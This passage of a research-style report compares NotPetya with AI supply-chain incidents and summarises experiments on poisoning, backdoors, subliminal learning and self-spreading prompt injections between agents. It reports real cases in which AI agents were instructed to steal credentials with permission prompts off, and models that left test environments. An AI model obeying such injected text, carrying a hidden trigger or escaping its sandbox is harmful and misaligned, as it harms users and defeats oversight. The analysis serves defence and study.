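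Staff noticed the problem the next morning, at most 13 hours after the change. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Either the monitoring team xAI promised in May was not yet working or it was too slow. A rule about who may edit the prompt also doesn't help much when an update to other code brings old instructions back.

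In May, one person with the right access changed what a chatbot told users across a social network. An outsider could presumably have made the same change by stealing that person's login, just as the NotPetya attackers used a stolen M.E.Doc administrator's login. No outsider is publicly known to have changed a major hosted model in this way.

### Tampering with programmers' AI tools

Outsiders have tampered with software built around AI models. Amazon Q is an AI assistant for programmers, and its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had nearly a million installations in July 2025. An intruder used an overly permissive access token to add instructions to the extension's public source code for an agent to delete the user's files and then the user's data in Amazon's cloud. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July.

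This appears to have been an attempted wiper. Amazon said that a programming error kept the instructions from running and that no customer had lost anything. The company learned of the problem about six days after the release and replaced the extension. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the flaw was deliberate and that the aim was to embarrass Amazon. Either way, Amazon's checks did not keep the instructions out of an official update.

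An attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software with more than four million downloads a week from npm, caused harm in 2025. Attackers stole a publishing token and released altered versions on 26 August. These contained a script that searched the programmer's computer for credentials. The script also looked for AI agents already installed there, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and instructed them to find files containing passwords or cryptocurrency wallets, with the usual permission prompts switched off.

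The script then uploaded what it found to a new public page in the victim's account on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. Users reported the problem after about two hours, and npm removed the altered versions a few hours later. By then, the security company Wiz had seen more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens on such pages. The attackers used some of them to make thousands of private code collections public. The script also searched for credentials by ordinary means, so nobody can say how much the AI tools added to the theft.

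### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use more than a hundred AI models through one interface. Computers that run it often store keys for several AI suppliers, and sometimes for the company's cloud accounts. That makes it a good target for stealing credentials, and attackers altered it twice in 2026.

The March attack began at another supplier, when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system, which automatically tests and publishes new versions, fetched the altered Trivy and ran it. They name three mistakes: they had not locked Trivy to a specific version, they kept long-lasting publishing credentials in the build system, and they let every step of the process read those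 credentials.

On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to upload two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public package library for the programming language Python. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and login keys and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's. In the second version, the malware ran whenever Python started, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM, according to the security company Corgea (2026). An infected computer could therefore keep leaking credentials after PyPI blocked the download.

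The published figures for how long the versions were available disagree:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The first figure comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the second from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* and the third from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI ran the servers. FutureSearch's own log also supports it. A researcher there downloaded a fresh copy at 11:58 and found the malware in it. If the log uses UTC, that was 79 minutes after the 10:39 upload, long after the two shorter periods would have ended, and exactly when PyPI says it received its first report.

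That researcher had at first suspected that a runaway loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was making a computer misbehave. With the agent's help, the researcher traced the trouble to LiteLLM, and FutureSearch published a warning 72 minutes after the first symptom. The XZ Utils backdoor in 2024 was also discovered because a user investigated something odd.

People and programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. The altered versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, so nearly half of all installations were taking the newest version. Most of the rest were set to install a specific older version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs, also used specific versions, and its users were not affected.

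Pinning versions works only if the packages in between also pin theirs. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that relied on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them allowed the altered versions. A programmer could have installed one of these packages without having heard of LiteLLM.

### How many victims in March?

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one company's build system may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day, and some of those machines hold nothing worth stealing. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK estimated in August that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build systems, but CloudSEK described these figures as reconstructed exposure that still needed checking. Corgea adds that many of the organisations were probably exposed through Trivy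 before the altered LiteLLM appeared.

The best-documented victim is Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM and called itself "one of thousands" of affected companies. An extortion group, Lapsus$, said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, which Mercor did not confirm. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed, according to The Next Web (2026). Like customers of the companies that NotPetya hit, Meta lost the use of a supplier, though its own computers may not have been affected.

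The LiteLLM compromise was part of a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces it from Trivy on 19 March through npm packages and another security scanner to LiteLLM, and then to the telnyx package on 27 March. At each stage, the attackers could use stolen credentials to look for the next supplier, much as Shai-Hulud had done. Australian police later charged two men whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP.

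### LiteLLM again in October

After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the steps of their build system, began signing their Docker images and planned to replace long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Attackers breached the new system seven months later.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by the company's director of security and one of its engineers, begins on 27 May, when someone mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later.

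The agents in that system could propose changes to code on GitHub, so the system held a GitHub token. It should have held a limited token, but it held one belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of all the organisation's code. The attacker then ran build jobs designed to reveal other secrets and obtained the tokens of two engineers.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a device in the company's office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule so that it could publish fixes more often, and any engineer could now approve a release that another had started. The two-person requirement gave little protection because the attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter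 rule anyway, though this would have left more obvious traces.

The altered version appeared at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had frozen it by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to them. Docker users had been safe in March, but this time the images came from LiteLLM's official release system and probably carried valid signatures, as SolarWinds' altered Orion software did.

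Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models the logins could run. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, but the tests show that the attacker had obtained working credentials or at least expected to obtain them.

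PyPI recommends that programmers set their tools to ignore any package less than three days old. That setting would have kept out the altered versions in both March and October, because users or staff found them within hours.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, which is software for building agents, was compromised like LiteLLM. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* describes two altered releases that stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for build systems.

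### When an agent chooses the package

In the LiteLLM attacks, people or their build systems installed a package they already trusted. A coding agent may choose a new package itself, and attackers have begun to target that choice. Mario Vuksan describes one such campaign, PromptMink, in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), an opinion article for CyberScoop. His company, ReversingLabs, attributes the campaign to a North Korean group. In one case, a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. The attackers had written the package's documentation to persuade AI assistants more than human programmers.

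The article does not report whether the project lost money. It shows that the attackers got their package into a real project, which is a serious failure. But one case can't show how often agents make this mistake or whether they make it more often than people do.

Attackers also target AI agents already in use. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, according to Google, TeamPCP's newer malware tampers with the folders in which AI coding assistants work. To avoid detection, the malware also uses prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text placed in the material it reads as if it were an instruction.

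Agents can publish packages too. Researchers attributed more than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems, a public library for the programming language Ruby, to OpenAI's agents in May 2026. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages as malicious, but OpenAI says its agents were carrying out harmless tasks. Both could be partly right, since an agent can publish something harmful while working on a harmless task. Vuksan reports no victims. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that models had left test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

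Vuksan argues that limiting what an agent may do is not enough. A rule can allow an agent to install packages but can't verify that a particular package matches its description, so someone has to inspect the file first. ReversingLabs sells such inspection. The LiteLLM attacks support his point, because an agent with permission to install LiteLLM would have received the malware from the official source.

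Inspection can also fail. In early 2025, ReversingLabs found models containing a backdoor on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Some model files can carry code that runs when a user opens them. Hugging Face scanned uploads for such code, but the attackers had compressed these files in a format that its scanner couldn't open.

### The cases beside NotPetya

The delays in the table run from the release of the harmful change, except where it says otherwise.

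| Case | Channel | Reach | Delay | Damage | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | M.E.Doc updates, then company networks | Over 2,000 companies in Ukraine, and multinationals | 74 days from first backdoor to attack; about an hour from attack to collapse at Maersk | Mass loss of data; $1.8 billion at eight companies | Weeks or months of rebuilding |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New weights | Up to 500 million users | 3 days to first correction, 5 to full rollback | Flattering, sometimes dangerous answers; no count of harm | Model yes, users' decisions no |
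| Grok, May 2025 | Edited instructions | Users of X | Public reports the same day; reversal time unpublished | False and inflammatory posts | Instructions yes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions in new code | Users of X | 16 hours to shutdown | Antisemitic posts | Instructions yes |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Extension update | Nearly 1 million installations | About 6 days to detection | None known | Yes, through a new version |
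| Nx, August 2025 | npm package | Over 1,000 valid tokens exposed | About 2 hours to alarm, a few more to removal | Theft of credentials, exposure of private code | Package yes, leaked data no |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI package | Over 119,000 downloads | 1 hour 19 minutes to first report, 2 hours 32 minutes to blocking | Theft of credentials, breach at Mercor | Package yes, stolen data no |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | PyPI package and Docker images | About 49,000 downloads | About 1 hour 20 minutes to detection, 2 hours 40 minutes to full removal | Theft of credentials; no breach confirmed by 26 October | Package yes, stolen data no |
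| PromptMink, 2026 | Package chosen by an agent | One known project | Unpublished | None published | Unpublished |
| RubyGems uploads, 2026 | Packages published by agents | Over 2,000 uploads | Unpublished | None published | Removal of over 500 packages |

No AI incident has come close to causing as much damage as NotPetya. The GPT-4o update reached hundreds of times as many people as M.E.Doc had installations, but nobody has reported that it shut down a port or a hospital. The attacks on software packages did more measurable harm, mainly by copying secrets. Their victims could keep working while they replaced their passwords, whereas Maersk had to reinstall the software on its computers before most of its staff could work.

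The attackers' aims explain part of the difference. TeamPCP wanted credentials it could sell or use for extortion, so it had no reason to disable the computers it reached. It could have used the same access to delete files. Deleting files on a build machine might have done little harm, because companies often create such machines for a single job and then discard them. Deleting a company's cloud data with stolen credentials could have been much worse. The text in Amazon Q was meant to do something close to that, but according to Amazon, a programming error stopped it.

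The known damage may also still grow. Companies often learn of a theft only when someone uses what was stolen, and a credential taken in March works until its owner cancels it. The master key that let the attacker into LiteLLM in October had been exposed for more than four months, and the company had known about the exposure from the start.

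## Experiments on how faults spread through AI models and agents

NotPetya's attackers first corrupted M.E.Doc at its source, and their malware then spread from one machine to the next. Researchers have tested both stages on AI systems in the laboratory, usually separately. In some experiments they corrupt a model through its training, and in others they plant an instruction in one agent and count how many other agents adopt it.

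### A fixed number of documents

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to the training data. Data poisoning means planting material in that data to make the model misbehave. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the data, such as 0.1 percent.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a particular phrase with gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it. No model reliably learned to do this from 100 documents.

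The table shows how much the two assumptions differ. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
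| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest model and the largest. If their share of the training data mattered, an attacker would need about 22 times as many for the largest model, and developers could dilute the poison by collecting more text. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, and the result still depended on the number of poisoned documents.

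The fault was narrow and minor: the model produced gibberish after a phrase that hardly anyone types. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They found the same pattern for a model that switched from English to German, and for models that learned in a later stage of training to answer harmful requests after a trigger. But more clean training gradually weakened the language switch, and the researchers did not test whether a fault planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

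Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their documents first and developers can then inspect the data and the finished model.

### A fault that survives later training

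A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous fault, a backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1 percent poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this second stage of training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest.

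Because the researchers counted a result as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked, the average chance per attempt could have been as low as 8 percent. That would still be serious for an agent that encounters the same trigger many times a day.

The 0.1 percent share was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the less effective trigger, the rate fell from 20 percent to 1.4 percent in a single training run. They did not try the more effective trigger with so few documents. So the 250-document figure applies to simple faults like gibberish, and nobody has shown that it's enough to make an agent run a harmful command.

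Standard ability tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. A developer who released such a model to a small first group of users would probably have noticed nothing, as with the backdoor in M.E.Doc. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky steps, but they did not measure how well these defences work.

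Both teams put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so neither experiment shows how many would get past a developer's data selection and filtering. Their models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

For some faults, the outcome depends on the share of altered training examples rather than on a fixed number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference, for the United Kingdom for example, in a later stage of training. Altering 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as altering 4,000 of 10,000. The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably removed the preference, even when the filter had a full description of the attack. Audits of the finished model sometimes caught it. In most of these tests, though, the attacker supplied every training example, which made the attack much easier than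 slipping a few pages into a web collection.

### Models that teach other models

A fault can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a method called distillation, because it costs less than starting from scratch. In July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a side effect that they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and trained a "student" model on them. The student tended to name the owl as its favourite animal, though the sequences contained only numbers. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for instance, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

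van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it very uneven. After training on numbers from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the student of an ordinary teacher. Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students even moved the wrong way, naming elephants, dogs or tigers less often after learning from a teacher that loved them. Looking at the data would not have helped much, because a statistical test did little better than guessing when it tried to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

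In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission" and offer one reason for the unevenness. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The effect also depended on the instructions the student received. One student named the wolf in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 percent when tested under the same standard instructions as in training, and in 13 percent when those instructions were removed.

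Number sequences can pass on more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model that cheated at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the model without this training. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, so they had learned both the behaviour and its trigger.

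In both tests the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. When a student saw only the text, transferring the French habit took 50 times as many sequences, and the habit reached 17 percent at best. All the students in this study used LoRA, so the results don't contradict the finding that the effect disappears when developers train the whole model.

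Experiments mostly support the idea that this transfer requires a shared base model. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained Nvidia's Nemotron on Qwen's answers to unrelated questions. Nemotron scored 9.5 percent at counting letters, no better than before, though it reached 80.9 percent when they taught it the task directly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another open model, OLMo (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026).

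Draganov and colleagues found an exception, in which preferences passed from Google's Gemma to GPT-4.1 and several other models. The teacher model wrote ordinary answers rather than numbers, so its word choice may have carried some of the preference even after filtering.

A company that trains its models on outputs from another branch of the same family therefore runs the greater risk, and using an unrelated teacher removes much of it. Other defences are harder to apply because, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing ways to prevent the transfer require the developer to know which trait to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that traits related to the teacher's can also shift, so a test for one preference could miss another.

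### From one assistant to the next

In the best-known early experiment on spread between AI systems, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built e-mail assistants that stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones. They then sent a message containing a prompt injection instructing the assistant to copy the injection into its own e-mails. They called this self-copying prompt Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

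*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results of a test that used 2,000 e-mails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over 20 steps from one assistant to the next, assistants using Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the instruction and carried it out almost every time, while with Gemini 1.5 Pro the success rate fell to 64 percent.

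These models are now more than two years old. The experiment showed that such copying was possible, but because it took place in a controlled system, it can't show how far the instruction would spread among real mailboxes. People who read their assistant's drafts before sending them might have stopped the instruction from spreading.

Lee and Tiwari showed in the same year that an instruction could copy itself directly between connected agents. Later work has tested more routes and more defences. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes 14 kinds of injection against a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's design together cut the success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. But attackers can try again, and if attempts succeeded independently, 20 attempts at 4.2 percent would have a 58 percent chance of at least one success.

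*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines a setting closer to office work. Each person has a separate assistant with a private memory, and the instruction can spread only through files that people share. These files resemble the private network links that carried NotPetya between companies, but a person has to pass them on.

### "Mind viruses"

The most thorough recent study of how faults spread is *Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026). They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that an agent adopts and then persuades other agents to adopt. To find persuasive versions, they had a language model rewrite messages over several rounds and kept those that spread best.

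In the first experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one of them had secret instructions to convert the others. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its own notes clearly argued for the idea by the end. A harmless idea, that whales deserve protection, spread through teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 and teams of Gemini 3 Flash. A harmful one, that AI should dominate people, spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, who had to convert the rest, the spread usually stopped there.

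Even infected teams did little damage. Gemini agents went as far as sending commands over the network in one of 20 trials with the harmful idea. More often, they changed settings so that the idea would survive a restart, or discussed excluding agents that hadn't joined.

The second experiment tested whether a message would spread along a chain of agents. Two agents talked, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The infected agent of each pair then met a new agent. This time the message asked for a specific action, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Agents that had copied the message into the file of standing instructions they read at every start infected the next agent in 55 percent of meetings. For agents that had saved it elsewhere, the rate was 17 percent, mostly because they didn't bring it up again.

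Whether such a message spreads or dies out depends on this infection rate and on the number of meetings. At 55 percent, an infected agent that meets two new agents infects 1.1 on average, and the outbreak grows slowly. At 17 percent, each infected agent would have to meet six new agents for the outbreak to grow. The infection rate for messages that asked for an action stayed roughly steady from one meeting to the next, while ideas often changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into advice about the computers the agents ran on.

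Resistance varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the message on, even when the message was in its own standing instructions, and warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't always safer. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and others were in its fellowship programme, but they have published their code and transcripts so that others can check the work.

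The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agents' standing instructions warning about ideas that try to spread themselves. It stopped almost all infections, and it still worked when the researchers evolved new messages to get past it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Giving agents a task also helped, mainly because infected agents worked on the task instead of passing the message on.

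The test conditions favoured spread because the agents started with almost empty workspaces, could talk for ten turns or more, could edit their own standing instructions and had no human supervision. But the researchers optimised their messages mainly for two models and did not use the strongest known prompt injection methods, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Why the laboratory and the real world differ

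Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Their usual methods also failed on their own copy of such a network. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instruction. The only version that spread moderately well relied partly on conventional malware.

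This supports the view that current models and networks resist such messages better than the chain experiment suggests. Another explanation is that attackers have easier methods. An attacker who controls one agent in a programming team often controls the computer they all share, and on an open social network an attacker can more easily flood the site with posts. Shai-Hulud, the self-spreading program that hit npm in 2025, used stolen credentials and did not have to persuade anyone. If this is the main reason, attacks using such messages may become more common once companies run many specialised agents and the agent with valuable permissions is several steps away from any outsider.

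Outbreaks may also have gone unnoticed inside companies, where outsiders can't search agents' messages as they can on Moltbook. A large outbreak would be hard to hide, because a message that copies itself leaves many copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also qualifies a result about agents that write harmful skills and then reuse them, describing it as conditional on its test procedure and "not a universal worm claim".

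The lack of known cases is less reassuring for poisoned training data. The faults in GPT-4o and Grok came from their suppliers' own changes and showed up in ordinary conversations within days. A planted fault with a trigger is meant to stay hidden until someone uses the trigger, so a model could carry one for years without causing an incident. The lack of cases may also mean that nobody has succeeded, since an attacker has to get enough documents past the filters and then wait months for a developer to train and release a model. There isn't enough public evidence to determine which explanation is right.

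None of these experiments corrupted a model in training and then followed the fault through a network of agents, which would be the closest equivalent to NotPetya. The spread between agents would also differ from NotPetya's spread between computers, because an agent can refuse, forget or garble a message, while a Windows computer that received a valid administrator's login ran NotPetya automatically. But agents that run on the same poisoned model would not need to pass the fault to one another, because each would already contain it and would only have to encounter the trigger.

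## Whether the comparison with AI holds

Agents that share a model could fail together without ever being in contact, and this possibility connects NotPetya with AI. The argument from one to the other has five premises:

1. Many organisations depend on the same AI component.
2. Its supplier can change it for all of them at once.
3. The component has wide permissions in their systems.
4. A fault can stay hidden in it until it acts.
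5. Once the fault acts, people can't respond in time.

If all five are true, a single fault could harm many organisations before anyone could correct it. All five were true for M.E.Doc's customers on 27 June 2017. A component that meets only some of them is less dangerous. For example, a fault in a program with few permissions could reach every customer and still do little harm.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

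The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the market for general-purpose AI as highly concentrated. Developing a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most newcomers out. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), warns that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one of these models can affect every application that depends on it.

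The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, divides the supply of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) into five layers.

| Layer | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Specialised chips | Highest of the five |
| Cloud computing | High, with a few global companies |
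| Training data | Advantage for companies that already have many users |
| Trained models | Tendency towards a few suppliers, which open-weight models may weaken |
| Applications | Varies with the use |

Some companies sell products at several layers of the AI supply chain, so a bank that buys two different models as a precaution may still depend on one cloud company to run both.

The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that the top three cloud providers account for 73 percent of AI infrastructure across financial firms. That is the combined share of three companies, whereas an estimated 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc. The figure also doesn't show how many firms use the same model. The first premise is well supported for chips and cloud computing, and probably true of models, though the evidence for models is less exact.

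### Why sharing a component matters

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. In computing, it means that many organisations rely on the same component, so one fault can affect many of them at once. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Windows, which then ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers.

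"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" distinguishes between having spare copies of a system and having different kinds of system. Spare copies protect against random faults but not against an attack that can reach every copy, as Maersk found with its 150 domain controllers. The paper's publisher, a computer-industry association, had long opposed Microsoft's market power and so had an interest in the conclusion. But NotPetya later spared Maersk's Linux servers, as the paper's argument would predict.

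Microsoft tried to add variety within a single product. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to make attacks harder, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Such scrambling can stop an attack that depends on every copy being arranged in the same way, but not an intruder with a valid administrator's login, which works however the code is arranged.

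To see what sharing a system changes, suppose that ten firms have separate systems that each fail independently on 1 percent of days. Another ten firms share one system that also fails on 1 percent of days.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year, counting each firm | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days with at least one firm down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Days with two or more firms down | 0.43% | 1% |
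| Days with all ten firms down | 1 in 10 to the power of 20 | 1 in 100 |

The expected number of failures is the same in both groups. Among the firms with separate systems, some firm fails about every ten days, but they will almost never all fail at once. The firms that share a system all fail together three or four times a year.

If each failure did the same damage regardless of the others, the two arrangements would do equal damage on average. But customers can often turn to another firm when one fails, and after NotPetya, customers with several alternative suppliers had no measurable loss. If damage instead grows with the square of the number of firms down, one failure does 1 unit of damage and ten simultaneous failures do 100. The average daily damage is then 0.109 units with separate systems and 1 unit with the shared one.

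The shared system would have to fail about one-ninth as often to do as little damage. A large supplier might achieve that, because it can afford better engineers and more testing than ten small firms. Sharing a component is therefore not always a mistake.

### Harm without a breakdown

A shared algorithm can also do harm without malfunctioning. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is also available to its competitor. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

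Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one excellent candidate and two poor ones. A firm's own ranking puts the excellent candidate first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 70 percent of the time. When either ranking puts a poor candidate first, the excellent one is equally likely to come second or third.

If both firms make their own rankings, one of them hires the excellent candidate 88 percent of the time, because the second firm often corrects the first firm's mistake. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 85 percent, because the second firm works from the same mistaken list. But a firm that goes back to its own ranking while the other keeps the algorithm lowers its own chance of hiring the excellent candidate from 42.5 to 40.5 percent. Competition can therefore lead firms to share a system even when they would all do better with separate ones.

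*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares how often all such systems fail the same person with how often this would happen by chance. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants and their mistakes are independent, both would wrongly reject the same 1 percent. If both wrongly reject the same 5 percent instead, shared failures are five times as common as chance would predict.

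In their tests, training systems on the same data reliably increased shared failures. Building them on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Adding a small trained layer to an unchanged model caused more shared failures than retraining the model itself. Two companies that start from the same AI model therefore don't necessarily end up with systems that have the same faults.

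Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against some of their critics, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that sharing a hiring algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed if the number of jobs stays the same. With three candidates and two jobs, one person goes without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

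Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms of equal quality provide more information, as in the hiring example. A single system could combine the judgements of many algorithms and do at least as well, but they are unsure whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds a limit to the losses in a model hiring market and concludes that these losses don't seem grave.

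These defences apply to decisions about who gets something. If a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects one person, someone else gets the job. The defences don't apply to breakdowns, because a wiper that disables ten ports reduces the total number of working ports.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

NotPetya worked in much the same way on every Windows computer, but AI systems often make different mistakes for different users, because people ask different questions and a model's output is usually partly random. A faulty model might give one bank a wrong answer and the next a sound one.

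Models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore give a company less protection than it expects.

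*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures correlated errors among AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between the errors of two agents on the same model averaged about 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. *N* agents with an error correlation of ρ are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten of these agents are equivalent to about 1.4. The group of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2 percent.

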